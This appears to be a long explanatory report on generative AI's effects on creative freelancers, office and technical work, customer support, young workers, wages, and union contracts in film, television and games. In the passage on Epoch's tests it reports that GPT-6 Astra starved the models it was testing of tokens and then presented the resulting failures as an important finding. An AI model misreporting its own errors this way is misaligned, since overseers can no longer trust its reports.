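In surveys, some illustrators, translators and novelists say they have already lost work or income to AI. The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024 and received 787 replies. Of the illustrators, 26 per cent said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37 per cent said it had lowered the value of their income. The figures for translators were 36 and 43 per cent. In a later survey by the UK's Association of Illustrators, about a third said they had lost work to AI, losing an average of £9,262 each. In a 2025 survey of 258 published novelists by Cambridge researchers, 39 per cent said AI had already reduced their income.

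The main weakness of these surveys is that people choose whether to answer. Suppose a society has 12,000 members, of whom 1,200, or 10 per cent, have lost work to AI. If 20 per cent of those 1,200 reply but only 4 per cent of everyone else, the society receives 240 replies from people who lost work and 432 from people who didn't. It would report that 36 per cent of respondents had lost work, more than three times the share among all members. A larger sample wouldn't correct this if the response rates stayed the same.

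The surveys also have no comparison group. Freelancers lose clients every year, and clients seldom explain why they leave. An illustrator may blame AI for a budget cut, or fail to realise that a former client now generates its own pictures. The true figure could be higher than reported, because people who gave up illustration may have let their membership lapse. Surveys of arts graduates could help with this last problem. The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project, for example, contacts former students of American arts programmes whatever they do now, although they too can ignore the questionnaire.

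Surveys of musicians have mostly asked about fears. In 2024 GEMA and its French counterpart, SACEM, published a survey of more than 15,000 of their members, in which 71 per cent feared that AI would make it impossible for musicians to live from their work. That figure does not measure how much they had already lost.

The lost-revenue figures that newspapers quote are often forecasts. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties, predicted in December 2024 that by 2028 AI would put 24 per cent of music creators' revenue and 21 per cent of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk. CISAC has an interest in the subject, and its forecast depends heavily on what is still largely a guess about how often people will choose generated music or video over what they would otherwise have paid for.

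### Lower pay and fewer jobs for beginners

Freelancers can be worse off even if they keep all their clients. Many translation agencies now run a text through a machine and pay a translator to correct the result, which the industry calls post-editing. If an agency pays half its usual rate for this, but correcting the text takes 70 per cent as long as translating it, the translator's hourly pay falls by 29 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71), even if she has as many hours of work as before. Some translators also find the work duller.

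Clients are also asking other writers and designers to repair machine output. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a *Guardian* report that adverts for such work had risen by 87 per cent and that freelancers complained of low offers. Clients who got the first draft free may expect the corrections to be cheap, although a bad draft can take longer to fix than to rewrite. The rise could be from a very low starting point, so it doesn't show that repair work makes up for lost commissions.

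Beginners seem to be losing openings fastest. Huxiu reports that entry-level projects fell from almost 15 per cent of all projects on Upwork in 2024 to less than 9 per cent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3 per cent, while the whole market shrank by 19.1 per cent. This left about 13 per cent fewer entry-level projects than if they had declined at the same rate as the market. Upwork told investors that AI was affecting contracts worth $500 or less, which new designers might use to build a portfolio.

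Experienced freelancers are also losing work. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with the best records lost more contracts and income than others in the same occupation. Teutloff and colleagues also found demand for replaceable skills moving away from experts, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market*. AI can hurt both beginners and experienced freelancers because it removes many of the simple jobs that beginners depend on, and in the jobs that remain, clients have less reason to pay extra for a long record if a cheaper freelancer with a chatbot can produce something similar.

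Average pay per job can rise while this happens. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that the remaining jobs in writing, coding and image creation were more complex and better paid. In a hypothetical market with 60 simple jobs at $50 and 40 complex ones at $400, clients pay $19,000 in total, an average of $190 per job. If AI eliminates half of the simple jobs, the average rises to $250, but no freelancer earns more for the same job and total pay falls to $17,500.

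### Creative work that is growing

Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* reports that some freelancers are doing better than before, while translation, basic copywriting and simple design suffer. According to the website Self Employed, Upwork found that demand for explicitly AI-related skills rose by 109 per cent in a year, and by 329 per cent for generating and editing video with AI. Upwork also found that demand for creative skills without AI remained strong, which is hard to reconcile with Vollna's count of adverts. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, and its report *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* calls replacement by AI "real, but limited and transitional".

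More work with AI doesn't always mean better pay. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork grew by 90 per cent in the year to early 2026, while the average contract paid 13 per cent less. In 2025 Upwork told Axios (*AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*) that freelancers doing AI work earned over 40 per cent more per hour than others. A newer study by OpenAI and Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, suggests that much of this premium may reflect the kind of work involved. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that, among adverts from the same month and narrow category of work, those involving AI offered only 1.5 per cent more per hour. Their fixed budgets were 52 per cent larger, but the projects may have been bigger too.

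The new jobs also may not suit the people who lost the old ones. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), a study of the platform Freelancer.com, found that 49 per cent of adverts related to ChatGPT were for building it into software. Another 27 per cent were for reproducing content that people would otherwise have made. A copywriter could do the second kind of job but would need new training for the first.

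Artists can benefit from using image generators. Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee of Boston University studied more than four million works by over 50,000 members of an art-sharing site. Those who adopted the tools produced 25 per cent more work, and viewers became 50 per cent more likely to mark it as a favourite. However, the average novelty of their pictures fell, and favourites are not income. If most illustrators draw faster and the number of commissions stays the same, clients will gain more than illustrators do.

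Demand for human-made work may protect some artists. In several experiments, people valued the same picture less when they were told that AI had made it. A painter who sells to collectors can benefit from this preference, because collectors want to know who made the work. It offers less protection to someone who draws vegetables for a supermarket leaflet, because shoppers never see the artist's name.

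## Which office and technical tasks are being automated

The effect of AI is harder to see in office jobs than in freelance work. A freelance copywriter loses income as soon as a client stops sending work, but an office worker usually keeps their job, at least at first, when a machine takes over one of their tasks. Researchers have measured what AI could do, what people use it for, how well it does the work, and what happens to jobs and pay. News reports often confuse these four measurements. A headline such as "AI can do 60 per cent of customer service" might be about any of the first three.

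Customer service representatives handle questions and complaints by phone, email or chat. They are a good occupation to follow through all four because about 2.7 million Americans do this job and many of the main studies cover it.

### What AI could do

Exposure scores usually start from O*NET, an American government database that divides 923 occupations into 18,796 tasks. In the best-known method, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, people and a language model label each task. A task is directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It is indirectly exposed if the model would need extra software to do so, such as access to customers' accounts. One version of the score gives indirect exposure half weight:

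exposure = (D + ½I) ÷ N,

where D is the number of directly exposed tasks, I the number of indirectly exposed tasks and N the total. Here is how it might work for a customer service representative, with invented tasks and labels.

| Task | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Write a follow-up email | Direct |
| Explain a charge on a bill | Indirect |
| Change a customer's address | Indirect |
| Calm an angry caller | None |
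| Decide whether to break the refund rules | None |

The job's exposure is (1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40 per cent. It would be 20 per cent if only direct exposure counted, and 60 per cent if indirect exposure had full weight. How indirect exposure is counted matters just as much for the whole economy. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that language models alone are relevant to most tasks in only 1.8 per cent of American occupations, but the share rises to over 46 per cent if they are combined with other software. The same research estimated that AI could do only about 1.86 per cent of tasks without human oversight. These estimates are from 2023, and companies have since built much of the extra software.

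Ranjit and colleagues use a different score, which links tasks to AI patents. They count a task as exposed if its score is in the top quarter. This is a reasonable way to compare tasks, but it doesn't measure how many tasks AI could do, because a quarter of them would count as exposed even if AI could do none of them.

They also surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks. Workers tended to associate the exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with relationships and in-person contact. If customer service follows this pattern, AI may take over the more satisfying problem-solving and leave workers to handle angry callers.

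### Exposure scores and what happened next

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared an older and a newer score with changes in American jobs and wages between 2019 and 2024.

The older score comes from a 2017 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which is the source of the claim that 47 per cent of American jobs are at high risk of automation. Experts judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, and a classifier trained on those judgements estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne expected creativity, social skills and dexterity to be hard for machines, so writers got a probability of only 3.8 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for customer service representatives.

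Researchers at Microsoft built the newer score from 200,000 conversations in 2024 with Copilot, the company's chatbot. It combines how many of an occupation's activities people use Copilot for, how often Copilot completes them, and how much of each activity it can handle. Customer service representatives scored 0.44 and writers 0.45, both among the highest. The completion rates do little to distinguish occupations, since they are 0.86 for most office jobs and 0.99 for dredge operators, who scored 0.00 overall. The score therefore depends mainly on what people ask Copilot, so it is partly a measure of use.

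| Occupation | Older score | Newer score | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.96 | 0.35 | −47% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.66 | 0.36 | −40% |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 0.38 | −33% |
| New accounts clerks | 0.99 | 0.36 | −12% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 | −7% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |
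| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.38 | +9% |
| Management analysts | 0.13 | 0.35 | +26% |
| Market research analysts | 0.61 | 0.35 | +27% |

Switchboard operators and management analysts have the same newer score, yet the number of operators nearly halved while the number of analysts grew by a quarter. Overall, employment rose by 4 per cent in the occupations with the highest newer scores and fell by about 1 per cent in those with the lowest. The older score tracked employment changes slightly better. Occupations it rated at low risk of automation grew by 8 per cent on average, while those at moderate risk shrank by 6 per cent and those at high risk by 3 per cent.

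High-risk occupations did better than moderate-risk ones largely because the averages give every occupation equal weight and the high-risk group includes fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131 per cent. Without them, the average high-risk occupation would have shrunk by about 6 per cent too.

Broady and colleagues don't claim that AI caused any of these changes, and the period includes the pandemic. The employment figures also lag, because each year's government estimate combines three years of survey responses. About half the responses behind the 2024 figures date from before ChatGPT's release. The comparison is good evidence that a high score doesn't automatically lead to job losses, but weak evidence about the effects of chatbots.

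### What people use AI for

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task ("translate this document") or asks for changes to Claude's work ("make it more casual"). It classifies a conversation as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, asks Claude to check something, or wants to learn.

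According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, augmentation made up 53 per cent of conversations on Claude's website and app in February 2026, up from 52 per cent the previous November. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic classed 77 per cent of use as automation in September 2025. That share had fallen sharply by February, according to the index's March edition (Anthropic, 2026). The fall may not mean that businesses were delegating less, because more of the traffic now came from Claude Code, a coding tool that splits one job into many small requests.

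The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) shows that people delegate more to Claude in some products than in others. A typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Claude's autonomy, rated from 1 to 5, averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat. About two-thirds of this gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task, and the rest from differences in what they were making.

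The split between automation and augmentation doesn't show how many jobs are at risk, and Claude's users aren't typical workers. Computer and mathematical work accounted for 35 per cent of conversations on Claude's website and app in February, although only about 4 per cent of American employees have such jobs.

Customer service is one of the clearer cases of automation. The March edition notes that businesses often use Claude to automate support with payments and bills, and that Claude does a high share of customer service representatives' tasks in this way. It concludes that these jobs may be more likely to change.

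AI still does much less work than it could. In the June edition, Anthropic compares three estimates of how much of a job AI can do. Estimates based on what Claude already does are generally the lowest, users' estimates are higher, and theoretical exposure scores are the highest. Users may know of uses that the logs miss, but the survey also overrepresented people who rely heavily on AI.

### How well AI does office work

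GDPval, a test from OpenAI, compares AI with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to America's gross domestic product (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For each task, a model and a professional each produce a piece of work, such as a report or spreadsheet, and another expert compares the two without knowing which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers its work or calls a tie.

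In 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models' work was approaching the quality of experts' work. In 2026 OpenAI reported that experts rated GPT-5.5's work at least as good as a professional's on 84.9 per cent of these tasks, compared with 80.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Newer models have no comparable score. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results from a variant called GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings, as in chess. If two models have ratings A and B, the expected score of the first against the second is

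1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

The best version of GPT-5.6 is rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 is rated 1,494, so GPT-5.6 should win about 81 per cent of their contests. Claude Fable 5, rated 1,760, is almost level with GPT-5.6. By these ratings, models have improved rapidly since GPT-5.5, but OpenAI lists no rating for human professionals. OpenAI published no GDPval result for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

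GDPval, like the Remote Labor Index, supplies the instructions and files, which an employee often has to find first. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it can do that share of office work.

Customer service representatives are among GDPval's 44 occupations, but comparing finished documents isn't a good test of a job that consists mainly of conversations. τ²-bench, from the software company Sierra, is a closer test because a model has to solve a simulated customer's problem while following company rules. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 succeeded on 98.7 per cent of the benchmark's telecoms cases. Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones, but the result suggests that AI can already handle many routine requests.

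### Administration and analysis

Clerical work includes some of the easiest office tasks to automate. In January 2026 Anthropic weighted each occupation's tasks by importance and by how often Claude succeeded at them, and found that Claude could do large parts of a data entry keyer's job. Jobs for switchboard operators and new accounts clerks were declining by 2024, but automatic phone menus and online banking had begun to reduce the need for these workers long before ChatGPT.

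Analysts use many of the same programs as clerks, but they must also decide which question to ask and whether to believe the answer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested how far AI could do this kind of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, gave models tasks its staff do regularly, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it sets for employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

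Hong and colleagues stress that 65 per cent is a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported this as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart.

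To do a task with many requirements reliably, a model must meet each one almost every time. If a report has ten independent requirements and a model meets each 95 per cent of the time, it will meet all ten only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Someone then has to check every report to find the 40 per cent with faults, which may take almost as long as writing the reports.

Automation can follow quickly once a model is reliable enough at a task. Epoch dropped basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right first time, and Epoch now partly automates making them in its daily work. Even so, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

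OpenAI's own results for longer analytical work are similar. GPT-5.6 scored 43 per cent on the company's internal set of management consulting tasks and 53 per cent on a test of financial work.

### Software

Software developers were early adopters of AI, and their output is better measured than most office work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise.

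This is an impressive result, but people who know their employer is counting pull requests can split one large change into two small ones. A low rate of reversals also shows only that the changes didn't cause obvious trouble, not that they were useful.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

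The gap between 180 and 30 per cent is less strange than it looks, because writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose coding takes up a share *c* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding *k* times as fast. In the same total time, a team can then produce

1 ÷ (1 − c + c/k)

times as many releases. A rise of 180 per cent makes *k* equal to 2.8. If coding takes 36 per cent of the time, the formula gives 1.30, or 30 per cent more releases. Even if coding became instant, there would be only 56 per cent more, because people would still have to agree on features, review code and fix problems that users report. The 36 per cent is chosen to fit the result, but it isn't an implausible figure.

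Reviewing AI's work is becoming a large task. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, employees' AI agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. Output per person has risen in coding, sales and contract processing. Anthropic sells AI and uses it more heavily than almost any other company, so its experience isn't typical, though it may show what is coming elsewhere.

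### Customer support

In customer support, AI may suggest replies to a human agent or deal with the customer by itself. Ranjit and colleagues cite research in which AI suggestions raised agents' productivity by about 14 per cent on average, and less experienced agents solved about 35 per cent more problems an hour. A company whose agents handle 14 per cent more calls an hour needs 12 per cent fewer hours for the same number of calls (1 ÷ 1.14 = 0.88). Whether it cuts jobs depends largely on how many more calls come in, as with radiologists and scans.

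Replacing agents can go wrong if the company misjudges demand. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. A month later the bank apologised and reversed the decision.

It is often unclear whether AI caused a particular job cut. Broady and colleagues cite the clothing company H&M's announcement in February 2026 that it would lay off 181 people at a customer service centre in Chicago. The announcement didn't mention AI. Companies also close call centres because customers prefer to use an app, or because agents in another country cost less.

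The broadest figures come from *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. They show employment in the world's call centres 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries, at about the time chatbots became common. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call centres move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

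The Philippines, where many foreign companies have their call centres, seems to contradict this. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026), the country's industry association says its contact centre and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of roughly 3 per cent.

The growth reported in the Philippines and the decline Revelio found can both be real. The Philippine figure includes people who do accounting and other office work for foreign clients, and it covers only 2025, while Revelio's covers nearly three years. Companies in rich countries may also be automating simple requests and sending the rest abroad, which would reduce employment worldwide while increasing it in the Philippines. AI could make this easier, since it helps inexperienced agents most. However, the association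 has an interest in reporting growth, and the Philippines stands to lose more jobs than most countries if AI takes over the harder requests too.

In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell by 7 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while their average wage rose by 22 per cent. Prices rose by about 23 per cent over the same period, so their real pay hardly changed.

### Young workers and the economy as a whole

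The most worrying evidence about jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University analysed records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* In the November 2025 version, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI became widespread. Employment of young software developers and customer service representatives fell, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to augment their work.

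Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation to AI. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from almost zero in early 2022 to over 5 per cent by mid-2023, which made it expensive for technology companies to expand. Adverts for software jobs started falling before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for much of this by comparing workers within the same company in the same month, so that any change affecting the whole company equally cancels out. The pattern remained when they excluded technology companies. But a company that is short of money may stop hiring junior developers first, and their method can't fully separate that from the effect of AI.

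A large fall in employment among young workers can leave the national figures almost unchanged. Suppose one in ten workers in an exposed occupation is aged 22 to 25. If their number falls by 16 per cent and the number of older workers stays the same, total employment in the occupation falls by 1.6 per cent.

The Budget Lab at Yale University, which tracks the whole American workforce, found no such disruption in its first report, from October 2025, or in its early updates. It measures how much the mix of occupations has changed with a dissimilarity index,

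½ × Σ |share now − share then|,

which adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment and halves the total, so that a worker who moves from one occupation to another isn't counted twice. Since ChatGPT's release, the mix had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT.

The index would miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. Customer service representatives are about 1.8 per cent of American workers. If a tenth of them moved to other occupations, the index would rise by only 0.18 percentage points. If companies hired fewer 23-year-olds but kept more 40-year-olds in the same job, the index wouldn't change.

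Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations, including software development and customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time on average. Two years after ChatGPT's release, any average effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 2 per cent.

Strict employment law is unlikely to explain this, because Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily. The date matters more, since the records end in 2024, before agents that can work alone for hours were common. The study also compared workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that didn't. If customers everywhere ask ChatGPT instead of phoning a helpline, all helplines lose calls, whether or not they use AI, so this comparison would show little difference.

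### Slower wage growth

AI could also affect pay before it affects the number of jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*, describes a July 2026 paper by Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of the investment company Apollo. They compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to measure exposure to AI. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points slower in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. There was no statistically significant difference in employment.

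The lowest-paid quarter of occupations fared worst, at 10.7 points, and the best-paid quarter showed no significant effect. Slok and Edlich estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a combined $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. They conclude that employers are keeping the gains from AI by paying workers less rather than by employing fewer of them.

That conclusion depends on what happened to the less exposed occupations. In Broady and colleagues' figures, average wages rose by 13.4 per cent in 2023 in the occupations with the lowest Copilot scores, compared with 4.5 per cent in those with the highest. ChatGPT had been out for only a few months when the government collected the last of the 2023 data, so it can hardly have caused much of that gap. Broady and colleagues suggest that employers were short of manual workers and had to pay them more. If such shortages continued after 2023, exposed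 workers would have fallen behind even without AI. Apollo's measure also relies on one company's chatbot and covers 321 of about 800 occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in employment but little change in pay, almost the reverse of the Apollo results. Their monthly payroll data separate workers by age, while the Apollo results are for whole occupations. An occupation can lose young workers without its total employment changing much. Its average wage might even rise, because the missing workers would have earned the least.

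### Fewer hires instead of lay-offs

Employers can reduce their workforce without dismissing anyone. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few lay-offs but less hiring. Junior technical staff have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's own hires. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly want judgement and the ability to work independently, and put less weight on technical knowledge.

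Claude users also seem to think beginners are most at risk. In the survey for the June edition of the Economic Index, only 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. But over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent.

Call centres can shrink almost unnoticed because so many agents leave every year. Suppose a centre employs 100 agents and 30 leave each year. If it hires 28 replacements instead of 30, its workforce shrinks by 2 per cent a year, about the rate of decline that Revelio Labs found worldwide. Nobody loses a job, and the agents who stay may notice little difference, but people looking for their first job have 7 per cent fewer openings.

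## How unions and professions draw the line

A union can do little when a workforce shrinks because the employer hires fewer people, but it can negotiate over how the employer may use AI. The two sides then have to agree on what "AI" means. In 2023, American film and television unions and studios agreed on definitions of generative AI that exempted older software. The exemption seems to support the idea that workers object to generative AI in particular, though many of the rules that follow the definitions depend on something other than whether the software is generative.

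### What the screenwriters won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike (WGA, 2023) defines generative AI as "a subset of artificial intelligence that learns patterns from data and produces content" and gives ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples. The definition excludes "traditional AI", such as software for visual effects or for operational and analytical work.

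This is close to the everyday distinction, and the boundary is just as unclear. A program that makes an actor look younger may have learned from thousands of faces, and it produces new pictures, so it fits the definition of generative AI, but it also produces a visual effect. The overlap matters little for writers, because under the same article neither kind of AI can count as a writer.

Most of the article concerns pay and credit. A studio may generate a screenplay and hire a writer to rewrite it, but it must tell the writer where the text came from and pay for a full screenplay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000. Without the rule, a studio would save $60,000 by generating the first draft. Under the rule it saves nothing, and it also owes the further payment due when a writer has no earlier material to work from. The generated text can't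 reduce the writer's credit either. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, the second gets only the rewrite fee.

Writers may use a chatbot if the company consents. The company can refuse, for example because machine-written passages might weaken its copyright, but it can't require anyone to write with ChatGPT. It can require writers to use a plagiarism checker, even a generative one, so the rule depends on whether the software does the writer's job.

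Nothing in the article stops studios from generating scripts, and they don't have to tell audiences when they do. The two sides also left open whether AI developers may train models on scripts, although the union's magazine, Written By, calls such training "mass theft".

On its *Know Your Rights* page, the WGA tells writers to refuse AI transcription when they pitch an idea, because a transcript amounts to free written material. The union's advice therefore covers at least one tool that doesn't compose original text. The objection is to unpaid work, and it would also apply to a transcript made by a human stenographer.

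### Actors and their digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, ended its own strike in November 2023 with a contract that has a similar definition and exemption. Its strictest rules, however, cover digital replicas, which imitate a real performer's voice or appearance (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). These rules apply to replicas made with any digital technology, generative or not.

A producer who wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice and get signed consent. To use the replica in new scenes, the producer generally needs consent to a "reasonably specific" description of the use, and must pay the actor for the days they would have worked on those scenes. Using the replica in another film requires separate consent and negotiation. Producers don't need consent for routine editing such as noise reduction, or for changes that leave a performance substantially as scripted.

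The rules were much weaker for synthetic performers, which generative AI creates without imitating anyone recognisable. They were the most fully generative product and had the fewest restrictions, because there was no identifiable person to ask for consent. A producer who used one in place of an actor had only to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any". A real actor had to consent only if the producer typed the actor's name into the program to get their eyes or nose, and the result was recognisable.

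Video game performers got similar terms after striking from July 2024 until June 2025. Their contract also exempts traditional AI and routine processing, such as changing the pitch of a voice, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Within 90 days of a game's release, employers must report how they used each replica.

Pay for a cloned voice depends on how much dialogue is generated with it. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* reports a session fee for every 300 generated lines of about ten words each, so 6,000 lines would earn an actor 20 fees. According to GamesBeat, the minimum for "real time generation", in which a character's dialogue is generated during play, is 7.5 times the normal scale. This is presumably because the number of lines isn't fixed. Performers' consent lapses if the use no longer matches its description,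 and they can suspend their consent during a strike.

The law firm Davis+Gilbert points out that much of this applies only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. A studio that blended 50 actors' voices into one that nobody recognised might owe none of them a session fee, although it would need just as few actors for its next game as a studio that copied a recognisable voice.

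### The 2026 negotiations

In 2026 SAG-AFTRA tried to close this gap for film and television. It was expected to propose that producers who used a synthetic performer pay a union fund what a human actor would have earned in the role. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised AI-generated actress. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios refused because they considered synthetic performers still hypothetical.

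Producers agreed not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show this value over both a live actor and a digital replica. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) adds that if a producer breaks the rule, the union can seek damages higher than an actor's pay for the role.

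Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that AI actors and replicas can do almost the same things, so a producer who wants a dangerous stunt could usually use a replica of a paid actor. But the two sides did not define "significant additional value". A producer might argue that it includes saving money on actors to pay for a bigger battle scene, and an arbitrator would have to decide. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could discourage producers from using AI actors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that union leaders expect the use of AI actors to remain minimal.

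The union also won minimum pay for replicas that producers did not create themselves, and a ban during strikes on using replicas that require the actor's consent. From July 2027 producers will no longer be able to use a replica to dub an actor into another language without consent. In return for these and other gains, actors accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. Screen Daily (2026) reports that 91.4 per cent voted for it.

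The writers won less on AI. The agreement published by WGA (2026) adds only one new AI rule, which requires a studio to notify the union if it licenses scripts for training, and to discuss the licence if asked. The rule applies only if an outside company pays for the licence and trains a commercial system that the public can use, so a studio that trains its own model on its own scripts does not have to notify the union. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the union's summary "fairly light" on AI.

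Health insurance was a higher priority than AI for the union, whose members also have less work than they used to. The health fund will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions over four years, according to the WGA (2026) summary, but writers will pay more towards their own cover, and the earnings needed to qualify will rise to $53,773. Writers also accepted a less certain formula for some foreign television payments. Even so, 90.38 per cent voted in favour, according to the WGA (2026) ratification notice.

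Film directors negotiated different terms. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, reports that the directors' contract reinforces their authority over AI-generated footage and sets up employer-funded training, which suggests that directors expect to use the tools themselves.

### Trades without such contracts

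Most illustrators and translators are self-employed, and American competition law generally treats an agreement among self-employed people to set minimum fees as price-fixing. Many game developers are employees but have no union.

The organisers of the Game Developers Conference (GDC) survey the industry every year. In 2026 they heard from about 2,300 people.

| Effect of generative AI on the games industry | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
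|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| Positive | 21% | 13% | 7% |

Visual and technical artists were the most hostile in 2026 (64 per cent negative), but programmers were close behind (59 per cent), so the objection isn't confined to artists. About a third of respondents used generative AI at work, mostly for research, brainstorming, emails and code, and few used it to make game artwork. The respondents volunteered, and many had been through lay-offs that began before studios used much AI, which may have soured their view of anything executives promote. Still, opinion has changed a lot in two years, while the tools have improved.

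Translators can use a tool themselves and still object to how clients use it. In the Society of Authors' January 2024 survey, over a third of translators had used generative AI in their work, compared with about one in eight illustrators. CEATL, which represents literary translators' associations across Europe, has nevertheless argued that public money should not support machine-translated literature. A translator who looks up a phrase with a chatbot still earns the full fee, while one who is sent a machine translation to correct does not.

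German dubbing actors began boycotting Netflix productions in early 2026 over a contract clause that would let the company train AI on their recordings. Members of the British actors' union Equity had voted almost unanimously in December 2025, in a non-binding ballot, to refuse digital scanning on set until they had better protection.

### Nurses and dockworkers

Workers also object to systems other than generative AI. Two of the strongest union campaigns in the United States have been against software and machines that don't generate content.

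Many hospitals use programs that estimate how ill each patient is, and managers use the results to decide how many nurses a ward needs. In early 2024 National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses. Half said their employer used such a program, and about two-thirds of those said its scores didn't match their own assessments. The union opposes much of this technology and chose whom to survey, so these figures probably overstate discontent among all nurses.

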